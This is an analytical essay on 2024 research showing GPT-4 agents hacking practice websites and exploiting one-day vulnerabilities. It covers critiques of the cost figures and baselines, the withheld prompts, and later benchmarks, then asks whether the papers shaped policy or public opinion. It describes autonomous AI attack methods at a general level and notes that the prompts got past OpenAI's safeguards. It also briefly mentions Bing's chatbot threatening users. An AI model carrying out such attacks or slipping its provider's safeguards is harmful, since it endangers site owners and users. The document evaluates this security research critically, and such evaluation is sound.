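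Shanchieh Yang, a cybersecurity researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, also thought the 87 per cent might be too high when Gregory (2024) interviewed him for IBM. But the small sample doesn't undermine the other main result, because a fall from 13 flaws to one when the descriptions were removed is far too large to be chance.

### How the researchers compared costs

In February the researchers measured five runs of the agent, which cost an average of $4.189 each in OpenAI fees. They divided this by the success rate of 42.7 per cent to get $9.81, the expected cost of one success, but the paper's introduction calls it the cost of an attempt.

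Fang and colleagues estimated that a security analyst earning $50 an hour would take 20 minutes to check a website for one vulnerability. They assumed five such checks, which would cost $83, and rounded this to about $80. Most of the agent's cost advantage comes from assuming five checks. If the analyst needed only one, the human cost would be about $17, which is less than twice the agent's cost instead of eight times.

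The $9.81 is also an average across very different sites. If every run costs about the same, a success costs roughly $5 on an easy site and $52 on a hard one. The test on 50 live sites found one harmless flaw, and a single run at each site would have cost about $210 in total.

The April calculation works the same way. An average run cost $3.52, which at a 40 per cent success rate gives $8.80 per exploit. The human figure of $25 is the cost of half an hour of an analyst's time, assuming the analyst always succeeds. The agent's figure leaves out the cost of checking by hand whether each run had worked. At $50 an hour, about eight minutes of checking per run would cancel the saving, though an attacker could automate some of the checking.

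Both papers warn that their cost estimates are rough. The university was less careful in the Siebel School's *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, which presents as a finding that agents hack websites more quickly and cheaply than people can. Neither paper compared the cost of using agents with that of the most obvious alternative, sqlmap, which is free.

### The missing comparison with existing tools

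Rohlf was right that the February paper does not compare its agent with sqlmap or Burp. These programs can work by brute force, sending one variation after another until something succeeds. Rohlf himself had automated blind SQL injection more than 15 years earlier. He also thought the agent took about as many steps as he would expect from older tools, or perhaps slightly fewer.

Sqlmap alone would have been a partial baseline, because it attacks databases and so applies to only four of the 15 sites. Those four produced 10 of GPT-4's 32 successes. Burp covers a wider range. Nobody knows how either program would have scored, because Rohlf didn't run them and couldn't have done so on the same websites.

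This objection doesn't refute the February paper's main claim. GPT-4 did hack websites without human help, and it chose its own attacks, which sqlmap doesn't do. But if free software would have hacked most of the same sites, GPT-4 added little to the danger.

Another of Rohlf's points narrows the claim further. In one successful attack, the agent read source code that showed how the site built its SQL query. Websites normally keep that code on the server, where visitors can't see it, so Rohlf inferred that the agent had help most attackers wouldn't get. The paper doesn't explain how the agent got the code. Rohlf also complained that GPT-4's success rates were low for a model that probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train. This objection is much weaker, because an attacker pays only about four dollars a run, not the cost of training.

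The April paper did compare GPT-4 with two widely used open-source tools: ZAP, which scans websites for flaws, and Metasploit, a toolkit with a library of ready-made exploits. Fang and colleagues reported that both tools scored zero. But GPT-4 had a description of each flaw and the tools did not. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, so the fairer comparison is one against zero.

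The abstract gives the scanners a score of 0 per cent on the whole set of flaws, but the researchers couldn't run the scanners on several of them, such as those in Python packages. There was still no human baseline, which was the first thing Gregory wondered about after reading the paper.

### Whether the agent looked up the answers

Rohlf's best objection to the April paper concerns web search, which the paper lists among the agent's tools. He followed links in the US government's vulnerability database to public exploits for 11 of the flaws. All the exploits were simple, and most were only a few lines long. The exploit for the ticket-booking system seemed to require only visiting a web address and reading the secret key it returned. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had probably found and used existing exploits. He thought this was a legitimate demonstration of automation, but no evidence that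 GPT-4 could write an exploit itself.

Fang and colleagues don't report how often the agent searched the web or what it read. Their run without CVE descriptions doesn't show whether the agent relied on reasoning or on search, because the score would have collapsed in either case. Without a description, the agent had less to reason from and didn't know what to search for. As Rohlf said, they also needed a run in which the agent had the descriptions but no web access.

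Rohlf tried a version of this himself, apparently on the runc flaw. He gave GPT-4 only the CVE description, and it failed because the description leaves out a technical detail that the public exploits include. He tested only one flaw, and he published no prompt or output either. He also didn't say whether GPT-4 had a terminal, which might have let it find the missing detail by trial and error.

Other evidence fits his explanation without proving it. TechSpot's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, a news story that mistakes the one-day flaws for zero-days, reported that GPT-4 needed further information from links as well as the full CVE description. The agent also wrote only about 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an average run of 24 actions, or about 70 tokens per action. That is enough for clicks and short commands, but not for long original programs.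 However, a short exploit takes few tokens to write whether GPT-4 or someone else devised it.

Copying probably doesn't explain every success. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found public exploits for 11, so at least two of the successes had no public exploit that he had found. The number is probably three, because Rohlf says the flaw with the Chinese description, which GPT-4 failed to exploit, came with a working example. Those successes may not have been original either, since academics had described ACIDRain in 2017 and the three WordPress flaws were public before GPT-4's training data ended.

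The title of the April paper is literally true, because an agent that finds a public exploit and uses it has still exploited a one-day vulnerability without human help. The web-search objection defeats a stronger reading of the abstract, in which GPT-4 worked out the exploits from the CVE descriptions. It also removes the support for the researchers' tentative suggestion of an "emergent capability", one that appears in the largest models but not in smaller ones. The title of Rohlf's reply is also too strong, because he showed only that the claim was unproved.

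A company that is slow to install patches can suffer as much from a copied exploit as from an original one. But attackers could already run public exploits without AI, and Rohlf pointed to many existing tools for automating each stage of an attack. The risk the agent adds depends on how much time and money it would save them. The April paper's only evidence on this is a guess that the same work would take an analyst half an hour.

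### The withheld prompts, code and logs

Fang and colleagues gave several reasons for not publishing their materials. In February, they said that criminals could use the results, and that security researchers commonly describe an attack in general terms without releasing the code, to give others time to add protections. They offered the details to other researchers on request. In April, they added that OpenAI had explicitly asked them not to publish the prompts. They also cited precedents, including OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which won an award at a leading AI conference even though OpenAI had not released everything.

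Rohlf found this strange because the techniques were old and the April flaws were already public. He argued that defenders need open discussion to prepare, and that everyone should assume attackers already have similar tools. Others in the security industry were harsher. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told The Stack that the April paper "shows no real evidence". The Stack messaged the lead author and got no reply. Rohlf doesn't mention asking for the prompts in either of his posts.

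OpenAI's request makes more sense if we think of GPT-4 as the vulnerable product. The February paper reports that OpenAI's systems did not block the hacking, so a working prompt was a kind of exploit. Researchers often keep an exploit private while the vendor works on a fix, and usually publish it afterward. Two years later, the group was still withholding its prompts and code, again at OpenAI's request.

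The missing prompts matter because much of the agent's performance depended on them. When Fang and colleagues removed the detailed prompt and the six documents, both of which they withheld from publication, GPT-4's score fell from 73 to 13 per cent. Anyone who repeated the experiment with a new prompt and got a bad result would not know whether the paper was wrong or the new prompt was worse.

In the April paper, Fang and colleagues noted that agents in a Google DeepMind study from around the same time seemed to do much worse. They guessed that the prompt explained most of the difference, but said it was hard to tell because the details of the other agent weren't public. Rohlf had a similar problem with the work of Fang's group, because the details of their agent weren't public either.

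The group's stated reasons don't explain everything it withheld. OpenAI's request in April concerned prompts, so it doesn't explain why the researchers published no logs of the agent's actions. The logs would have shown whether the agent opened the public exploits, and the researchers could have deleted the prompt from them. The websites used in February contained well-known types of flaws, and publishing the sites would have let anyone run sqlmap on them. Rohlf's argument for openness is strongest for the logs and websites, because releasing them wouldn't have put anyone in much danger.

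### Release policy and the data

The papers' recommendations are mild. Fang and colleagues asked the makers of language models to think carefully about deploying agents widely and how to use them for defence. According to the Siebel School, Kang also suggested a "two-tiered approach" to ChatGPT, with a limited model for the public and another for authorised developers.

The data give OpenAI a reason to watch its customers more closely, since its systems didn't stop a research team from using GPT-4 to attack websites. The case for Kang's two tiers is weaker, because the papers don't show that GPT-4 let attackers do much that they couldn't do with free tools.

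The February paper had even less evidence about open-weight models, since all eight scored zero. Fang and colleagues predicted that further training would make such models capable of hacking, and hoped this would prompt discussion of how to release them responsibly. The prediction turned out to be correct. The security company Forescout reported in 2026 that half of the models it tested could write working exploits on their own. One of the two most capable was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China. In February 2024, however, the main evidence for the prediction was that OpenChat tended to choose the right attack and then fail to carry it out.

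Open Philanthropy partly funded the February, April and June papers. The acknowledgements list only the funding, so they aren't evidence of anyone's motives.

### The zero-day paper and later tests

The group's third paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), dealt with some of these problems. It replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explores the website and decides what looks worth attacking. It then instructs a manager agent, which sends in specialists in attacks such as SQL injection and XSS. The team structure was meant to fix a weakness the group had seen in April, when an agent without a description of the vulnerability tended to stick with one type of attack.

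The flaws were all listed in the CVE catalogue, so they were not zero-days in the usual sense. The paper uses the term because the agents had no description of them. All had become public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the researchers made sure by hand that the agents didn't look them up. Schneier (2024) wrote on his security blog, in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, that the models were rediscovering vulnerabilities people had already reported, not finding new ones. The agents also had some help, since in the example the paper describes they logged in with a username and password that the researchers had supplied.

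The team scored 53 per cent on pass at 5 and 33.3 per cent per attempt. ZAP and Metasploit again scored zero, but the comparison is much fairer than April's because this time GPT-4 had no descriptions either. This is the group's best answer to Rohlf. The comparison still left out sqlmap. Fang and colleagues considered giving it to the SQL specialist but didn't, because some of its methods take longer than the ten minutes OpenAI's system allowed.

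The paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports 15 flaws but lists only 14. Its cost section uses a success rate of 18 per cent instead of 33.3, which gives $24.39 per exploit rather than about $13. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), the version that appeared at a conference in March 2026, has 14 flaws, two of them different from those on the original list. It gives the team of agents a success rate of 42 per cent within five attempts and 18 per cent per attempt, the rate the cost section had used since June 2024.

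Zhu and colleagues also gave the SQL specialist agent sqlmap, the program Rohlf wanted as a baseline, but they still didn't run it on its own for comparison. They published a list of the documents the agents read, which includes the introductory book *Web Hacking 101* and conference talks more than ten years old. In February 2024 the group had considered its six documents too sensitive to name, which looks overcautious given the new list.

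In the 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues also re-ran the April agent on the new flaws. Given descriptions of the flaws, it scored about 76 per cent on pass at 5, judging by the ratio they report. This comes close to the test Rohlf asked for, but the researchers also told the agent which parts of each website were vulnerable, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the ban on searching applied to this agent. When OpenAI's newer model o3 ran the team, it scored 36 per cent on pass at 5, slightly worse than GPT-4. In about 30 per cent of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the website.

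The original group ran those re-tests itself. Outsiders have run other experiments that are easier to check, but they used newer models, so their results don't show what GPT-4 could do in 2024. *ExploitGym*, a 2026 benchmark, packages its vulnerable programs so that other researchers can rebuild the same environments. Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the benchmark's test cases. Kang's group has also moved toward reusable tests with a benchmark, CVE-Bench.

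Heelan's experiment in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* best meets Rohlf's objections. In 2026 he gave two AI agents a vulnerability in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. There was no public exploit for them to copy. Both agents used the source code, debugging and trial and error to find a way to read and change the running program's memory, and they solved most of his challenges in less than an hour. Heelan put his code, a detailed write-up and the agents' raw output online, so anyone can rerun the experiment.

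## Whether the 2024 papers changed policy or public opinion

For the 2024 hacking papers to have the effect Rohlf feared, people had to believe them, repeat them, and then support limits on AI models because of them. Journalists covered the papers widely and often made the results sound stronger than they were, and by the end of July two official reports had cited them. There is much less evidence that the papers changed any decision.

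### What the press kept and what it dropped

New Scientist covered the website paper in February, and outlets including Axios, The Register, Tom's Hardware and Mashable covered the April paper. Kang told the Siebel School that the attention was "partially due to luck", because people with large Twitter followings had come across and shared his work.

The security press was not much more careful than the rest. Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) opened with the claim that agents using GPT-4 can exploit "most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems today". Fang and colleagues had tested 15 flaws, while the CVE catalogue had more than 200,000 entries. The article gave the sample size further down, but it left out that GPT-4 exploited 13 of the flaws when it had descriptions to read and only one when it did not.

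Kang supplied the article's best caveat when he told Dark Reading that GPT-4 "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do". This is close to Rohlf's distinction between what AI can do and what only AI can do. The article's one outside expert, Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, discussed his own tests of whether language models can recognise malicious code, but did not comment on the evidence for the 87 per cent figure. The reporter could not have used Rohlf's reply, which came out three days later.

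Two news sites misreported the April paper. In June, New Atlas' *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate* said that GPT-4 had exploited "87% of critical-severity CVEs" in the earlier tests. The 87 per cent was for all 15 flaws, of which only eight were rated high or critical. New Atlas also described one-day flaws as ones that have no fix yet. TechSpot called the flaws zero-days and reported that no patches existed at the time of the tests. A one-day flaw is usually dangerous because somebody has not installed a patch, and a reader who thinks there is no patch will also think there is nothing to do.

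Two readers corrected the TechSpot story in the comments. One pointed out that a zero-day can't have a published description. The other argued that GPT-4 had only retrieved other people's exploits. Rohlf concluded roughly the same thing, although the reader thought the exploits came from GPT-4's training data and Rohlf thought they came from the web.

Some coverage was more complete. IBM's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities* led with the higher figure but also reported that GPT-4's success rate was 7 per cent without descriptions of the vulnerabilities. It understated the drop by calling it "an 80% decrease". The rate fell by 80 percentage points, which is a relative decrease of 92 per cent.

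The university exaggerated too. The Siebel School introduced the research in an article claiming that ChatGPT's developer agent could "hack into websites without prompting", but the agent depended heavily on a detailed prompt. Some of the journalists who overstated the work were following the researchers' own institution.

### What readers were told to do

Almost none of this coverage called for control of AI models. Dark Reading advised installing patches quickly and warned in its subheading that "diligent patching will no longer be optional". Kang gave the same advice. According to TechSpot, he also raised the idea of security organisations publishing less detail about flaws, which would have limited information about software rather than access to a model, but he doubted it would work.

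Companies that sell security products could use the papers for marketing. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI is Now Exploiting Known Vulnerabilities* (2024) is a post by Dazz, a company whose software helped firms manage security fixes. Dazz acknowledged that some people thought 15 flaws was a small sample, then told readers that for programmes like the ones it served, "the stakes have clearly been raised". The post mildly inflates the threat, but it favours buying better patching software, which would benefit Dazz without anyone having to license or withhold GPT-4.

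The April paper also has an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI system wrote the entry, *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), and no official had to decide anything for it to appear. Its summary correctly describes GPT-4 reading public advisories, but the explanation below calls the flaws in those advisories zero-days, as TechSpot did.

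The OECD's monitor classified the paper as an "AI Hazard", its term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. The OECD attaches a notice that entries do not represent its official views, but the label is easy to quote without the notice. Someone who wrote that the OECD had classed GPT-4's hacking as a hazard would wrongly attribute the monitor's label to the OECD itself.

### Attention, citation and influence

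An author can cite a paper that didn't change their mind. Suppose a town council drafts a fireworks ban in September, a shed burns down in November, and the council's report on the ban mentions the fire. The fire didn't cause the ban. To say that it influenced the council, we would need some reason to think the council would have acted differently without it.

The same test applies to the hacking papers. If officials had chosen a policy before the papers came out, or had several other studies supporting the same claim, removing the papers would probably have changed nothing. If officials cited the papers but rejected restrictions, the papers can't have done much to strengthen the case for them.

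The test also misses influence that was never cited. A congressional aide might read about the 87 per cent, worry about it, and later draft a clause without citing a source. The best evidence that something like this could have happened comes from Kang, who told the Siebel School in May 2024 that he had "already spoken to some policymakers and congressional staffers" and that they seemed to be thinking about the problem. He said NIST was also thinking about it, and he hoped his work would help inform their decisions.

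This shows that Kang had access to policymakers. He did not name them or describe anything they did as a result, and a researcher has good reason to view such meetings optimistically. His two-tiered proposal was also modest. The version for authorised developers would be "a bit more uncensored" but harder to get.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in 2026 looks a lot like Kang's second tier, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that he influenced it, because OpenAI had already limited access to GPT-2 in 2019. In response to the group's results, an OpenAI spokesperson thanked the researchers and told The Register that the company was always working to make its systems more robust against such abuse, but announced no new restriction.

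### The interim International Scientific Report

The most prominent official citation came in May 2024, in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Governments had commissioned the report the previous November at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and 75 experts contributed, including nominees of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report's section on cyber attacks used the website paper for three purposes.

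The first was to support the statement that AI systems could carry out "narrow cyber tasks such as hacking a highly insecure website". This describes the experiment fairly, and arguably better than the title Fang and colleagues chose. Three other studies also supported the statement, so it did not depend on the website paper.

In the next sentence, Bengio cited the same paper as evidence that existing models seemed unable to carry out multi-step cyber tasks that need longer planning. Fang and colleagues had suggested the opposite in their abstract, which says GPT-4 could carry out complex SQL attacks that required it to work out a database's structure before extracting anything. But the data give some support to Bengio's reading, since GPT-4 succeeded in only 2 of its 25 attempts on the hard sites.

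The third use was a diagram of an automated attack, based on one in the paper. In Bengio's caption, a "novice hacker" gives the model some textbooks and security documents, points it at a website, and receives the details of a working attack. In the actual experiment, computer scientists picked the documents and wrote the prompt, then withheld both, and no novice took part. A real novice would have had to produce their own, and GPT-4's score collapsed without these materials, which suggests that this would have been a serious obstacle. The caption comes closer than anything else in the section to what Rohlf was worried about, because a reader who looks only at the diagram will come away with an untested claim.

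The section has another overstatement, unrelated to Fang and colleagues. Its summary says that AI *could* raise the expertise of attackers, but a few paragraphs later the text says, without citing a source, that AI systems reduce the cost and expertise that attacks require.

Overall, Bengio found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated attacks in a way that tipped the balance toward attackers, and he expected better models to help defenders too. But he noted that patches take time and labour to install, so attackers can strike before they are in place. The cyber section doesn't cite the April paper, which was entirely about this delay.

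An international panel took the website paper as evidence of a limited ability and declined to conclude that attackers were gaining an advantage over defenders. If governments learned about the papers through the panel, they received an account with most of the hype removed.

### The NTIA report on open weights

Two months later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a study of open weights, a subject that bears much more directly on controlling AI models. President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023, so it was under way before either hacking paper appeared.

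NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter covers what open weights add to the risks from weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks. It cites both papers, but one of the citations is wrong. NTIA cited the April paper for its suggestion that attackers might *fine-tune* an open-weight model for hacking, meaning train it further on examples of the task. Fang and colleagues prompted the models without fine-tuning them, and all eight open-weight models scored zero.

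NTIA may have confused two papers. Elsewhere in the chapter, it cites a 2023 paper led by Qiusi Zhan, who also worked on the website paper. The 2023 paper did study fine-tuning, but as a way to remove GPT-4's safeguards rather than to teach a model to hack.

NTIA handled the website paper with more care. In a footnote, it called the findings "initial evidence" and specified that they concerned closed-weight models. That qualification is important because NTIA's report was about open-weight models, which were not the subject of the paper's main result. The footnote also cites a January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The agency expected finding and exploiting flaws to keep depending on human experts in the near term, so any limited help from AI would mostly go to already capable attackers. It also thought that shortages of expertise, time and money might matter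 less as better models spread.

NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk of open weights "remains unclear" and probably varies with the type of attack and the skill of the attacker. Its reasons will be familiar to anyone who has read Rohlf:

- Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so AI might only continue the trend.
- Attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit.
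- Hackers with methods that worked might not bother to switch.

NTIA drew these points partly from a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models, not from Rohlf. Metasploit, the example used, had scored zero in the April paper. An agency looking for a reason to restrict models could have cited that score as proof that GPT-4 did what existing tools could not. NTIA was right not to do so, because the comparison had been unfair to Metasploit.

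NTIA also gave weight to how openness helps defenders. Firms can run an open-weight model on sensitive data without sending it to another company, and security teams that imitate attackers need access to the models attackers use.

NTIA advised that the government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights" for the time being, according to FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*. NTIA found too little evidence to establish either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. FedScoop reported that this could include requiring developers to undergo audits or disclose information, if appropriate, and that these requirements could extend to closed models.

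That is a request for a mild kind of control, which even weak evidence can justify. The hacking papers may have helped a little to persuade NTIA that there was something to look for. But they did not persuade it to limit open weights, which was the question it had to decide in July 2024.

### California's SB 1047

The biggest American fight over AI legislation in 2024 concerned California's SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February, when hardly anyone could have read the website paper. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse, and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The bill was an obvious candidate for a law that the hacking papers might have influenced, because one of the catastrophes it listed was a cyber attack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million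 of damage.

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold Biden's executive order had used four months earlier. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Wiener explained that the largest existing models had probably used about a tenth as much. He said that these models "do not yet possess hazardous capabilities" but showed warning signs, and that the next generation would need testing.

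Wiener attributed the warning signs to safety tests by developers and independent auditors, without naming any test. He could conceivably have heard of the website paper, but that would show very little influence. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee made the case for acting, it quoted other sources: the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, the one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and a think tank's warning that waiting for "concrete harms" would almost certainly mean acting too late.

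Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the bill made developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee replied that leading academics and industry leaders had publicly said otherwise, and quoted Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in support of the bill. This supports part of Rohlf's broader worry, since the committee answered a demand for evidence by citing distinguished people. But those people were talking about future models, and their views did not depend on Fang and colleagues having hacked 11 practice websites.

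California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) appeared in June, after two months of press reports that GPT-4 could exploit most of the world's published security flaws. The committee's staff asked whether GPT-4 could cause harm on the scale the bill covered, and answered "Possible, but unlikely." Their answer was about mass casualties and $500 million losses, so it doesn't contradict the April paper, but it does suggest that the press reports had not alarmed them.

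The June analysis also changed the bill's treatment of marginal risk. The March version had counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model, which is roughly the baseline test Rohlf asked for. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this wording was too generous to developers. It gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker might escape the law by pointing out that he could have used a knife himself.

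The committee replaced the test with a narrower exception for harms from information that the model provides but that is already public. This exception would have covered a model that told somebody about a public exploit, but probably not an agent that found the exploit and ran it, even though the attacker could have run it without AI. So the legislature weakened the bill's protection against exaggerated claims of danger, but a hypothetical example of a robot with a knife influenced that change more than GPT-4 did.

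Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

The same committee, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, later discussed particular cases of models hacking real systems in a 2026 analysis. It gave details such as the 17,600 actions that two OpenAI models took on the internet over five days in July, which shows that California's legislative staff name hacking evidence when they rely on it.

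### The 2025 export rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced a legal restriction on models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule mainly concerned computer chips, but it also included a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight AI models", according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). Companies would have needed permission to send those weights to many countries.

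BIS gave offensive hacking as one of its reasons, alongside chemical and biological weapons and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. It predicted that as "models continue to improve", wider access to them would let malicious people do all of these things. That reasoning doesn't depend on what GPT-4 could do in 2024. BIS also set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, well above the level of GPT-4, the model that Fang and colleagues tested. A rule meant to contain the danger they described would have had to cover that model.

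The rule also did not restrict open-weight models, so it avoided the kind of control that would have affected Rohlf's employer most. It did restrict what companies such as OpenAI could do with weights they had no intention of publishing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

An opponent of control might reply that the papers had the more general effect of making AI hacking sound like an established danger that officials could mention without proof. This could be true but is nearly impossible to test. Officials had been warning about cyber catastrophes for decades before GPT-4, as Brito and Watkins complained in 2011, and BIS was continuing that habit when it listed hacking among its reasons.

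### Public opinion

Most people did not read Dark Reading, so any effect on public opinion would have had to come through general news and social media. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT became popular and the two open letters appeared. It was 51 per cent in August 2024, a few months after the hacking papers, and 50 per cent in 2025.

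The big rise in concern came before the papers, and there was no visible change after them. This doesn't rule out a small effect, or a larger one among the few people who followed the subject. The question is also broad, so more worry about hacking could have been offset by less worry about something else. But if the papers had caused widespread alarm, the number would probably have risen.

The papers also had limited room to make regulation more popular. In the same August 2024 survey, 58 per cent of Americans were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far. Most people who wanted stricter rules had presumably never heard of a one-day vulnerability, so their views probably did not come from the papers.

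Experiments are better than polls at showing whether a message changes minds, because researchers choose at random who sees it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present-day harms, or something beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which participants worried about much more in every case.

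This gives Rohlf some support, because it shows that alarming headlines can raise concern even without data. But the headlines in those experiments were about the fate of humanity, a much larger threat than a flaw in a WordPress plugin. Concern about a danger also doesn't imply support for a particular remedy. Someone who reads that GPT-4 can break into websites might want the government to restrict GPT-4, or might want their bank to install security patches.

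A researcher could test Rohlf's claim directly by showing one group the 87 per cent headline and another the same result with the 7 per cent figure beside it, then asking both whether the government should limit who can use such a model. If the two groups gave similar answers, omitting the caveats would still be bad journalism, but it would have little effect on the demand for control.

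## The case for early warnings and the debate over evidence, 2024 to 2025

Defenders of the 2024 papers can say that somebody had to raise the subject before attackers did, whatever the effect on public opinion. In 2024 and 2025 this argument became part of a wider debate about how much evidence a government needs before it acts on a danger from AI.

### Reasons to warn before there is proof

Defences take a long time to build. A hospital that learns that attackers can automate attacks on its booking software may need a year to fund a replacement, test it and train staff. Governments are no faster. NTIA took nine months to study open weights, then recommended that the government collect more evidence. If researchers publish only after a serious attack, this work won't start until after the attack either.

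Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) accept this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, even though they are sceptical of most evidence about the dangers of open models. A developer that holds a model back can still release it later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so it can be worth waiting a while to learn more. But while the developer waits, defenders and scientists go without the model.

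Attackers can think of using chatbots without academic research. In the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Yoshua Bengio's panel wrote that state-sponsored groups were already exploring AI to survey their targets. If academics stopped testing models, attackers would still find out what the models can do, and defenders would know less. This is a good reason to do the research but a weaker reason to publish every detail, since attackers read papers too. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts partly for that reason.

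A clean safety record can also mislead. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. Partly because of those successes, engineers neglected safety warnings. A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI, because each new model is in effect a different system from the ones that earned the record.

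### The evidence dilemma

Bengio's panel called the choice between acting too early and acting too late the "evidence dilemma", and it faced a version of that dilemma before its own report was published. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note about these results at the front of the report, in which he also said that there was no public information about what o3 could do outside the tests.

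The panel found that AI systems could manage hacking tasks of low and medium complexity, but it could not tell whether further progress would help attackers more than defenders. A year later, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts described the risk of acting early slightly differently, warning that governments might entrench measures that don't work. Such measures can be hard to remove once an agency has hired people to enforce them and companies have paid to comply.

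The panel thought early-warning systems might make the dilemma less severe. Some of these systems require a developer to add particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The difference matters most when evidence is thin, because only the first kind of system lets a developer release a model that nobody has tested properly.

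### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues were replying to people who had called for "evidence-based" AI policy. These included Governor Newsom, who had used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047, and 17 researchers whose 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before a government commits heavily to a policy.

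The reply was that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes threatened users. The company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure in a laboratory, and much of their funding comes from the companies that regulation would affect.

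Casper and colleagues compared the demand for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. They quoted a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without reasonably positive evidence. The comparison is unfair to someone like Rohlf. The doctor was asking for evidence that already existed, since the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Rohlf was asking how GPT-4 compared with sqlmap, which nobody had tested.

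They also found that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the article did not declare, including one who was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The researchers should have disclosed these ties, but the ties don't make their argument wrong, just as Rohlf's job at Meta doesn't make his wrong.

The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between *substantive* and *process* rules. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with an AI system, much as a food law might ban an ingredient, while a process rule limits how the developer goes about it, much as a food law might require a nutrition label. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most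 advanced models, reporting serious incidents and having outsiders assess the risks. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

One worry is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how democracy should work. This is a good reply if the information is sound. But if a law required developers to report hacking tests and set no standard for them, a developer could submit a pass at 5 score with no baseline, and the government would then circulate the same sort of figure that misled readers in 2024.

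### Measuring what a model adds

Kapoor and colleagues published their method for assessing risk eight days after Rohlf's first post. They designed it for open-weight models, and it consists of six questions about any proposed misuse:

1. Who would do it, how, and with what resources?
2. How large is the risk already, without these models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What do the models add to the risk?
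5. How easily could defenders adapt?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) set out a framework for assessing the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. It applied the framework to seven studies of misuse, including the 2023 experiment in which volunteers asked Llama-2 about the 1918 influenza virus, and found the analysis incomplete in six. It noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself show that open models have made society less safe.

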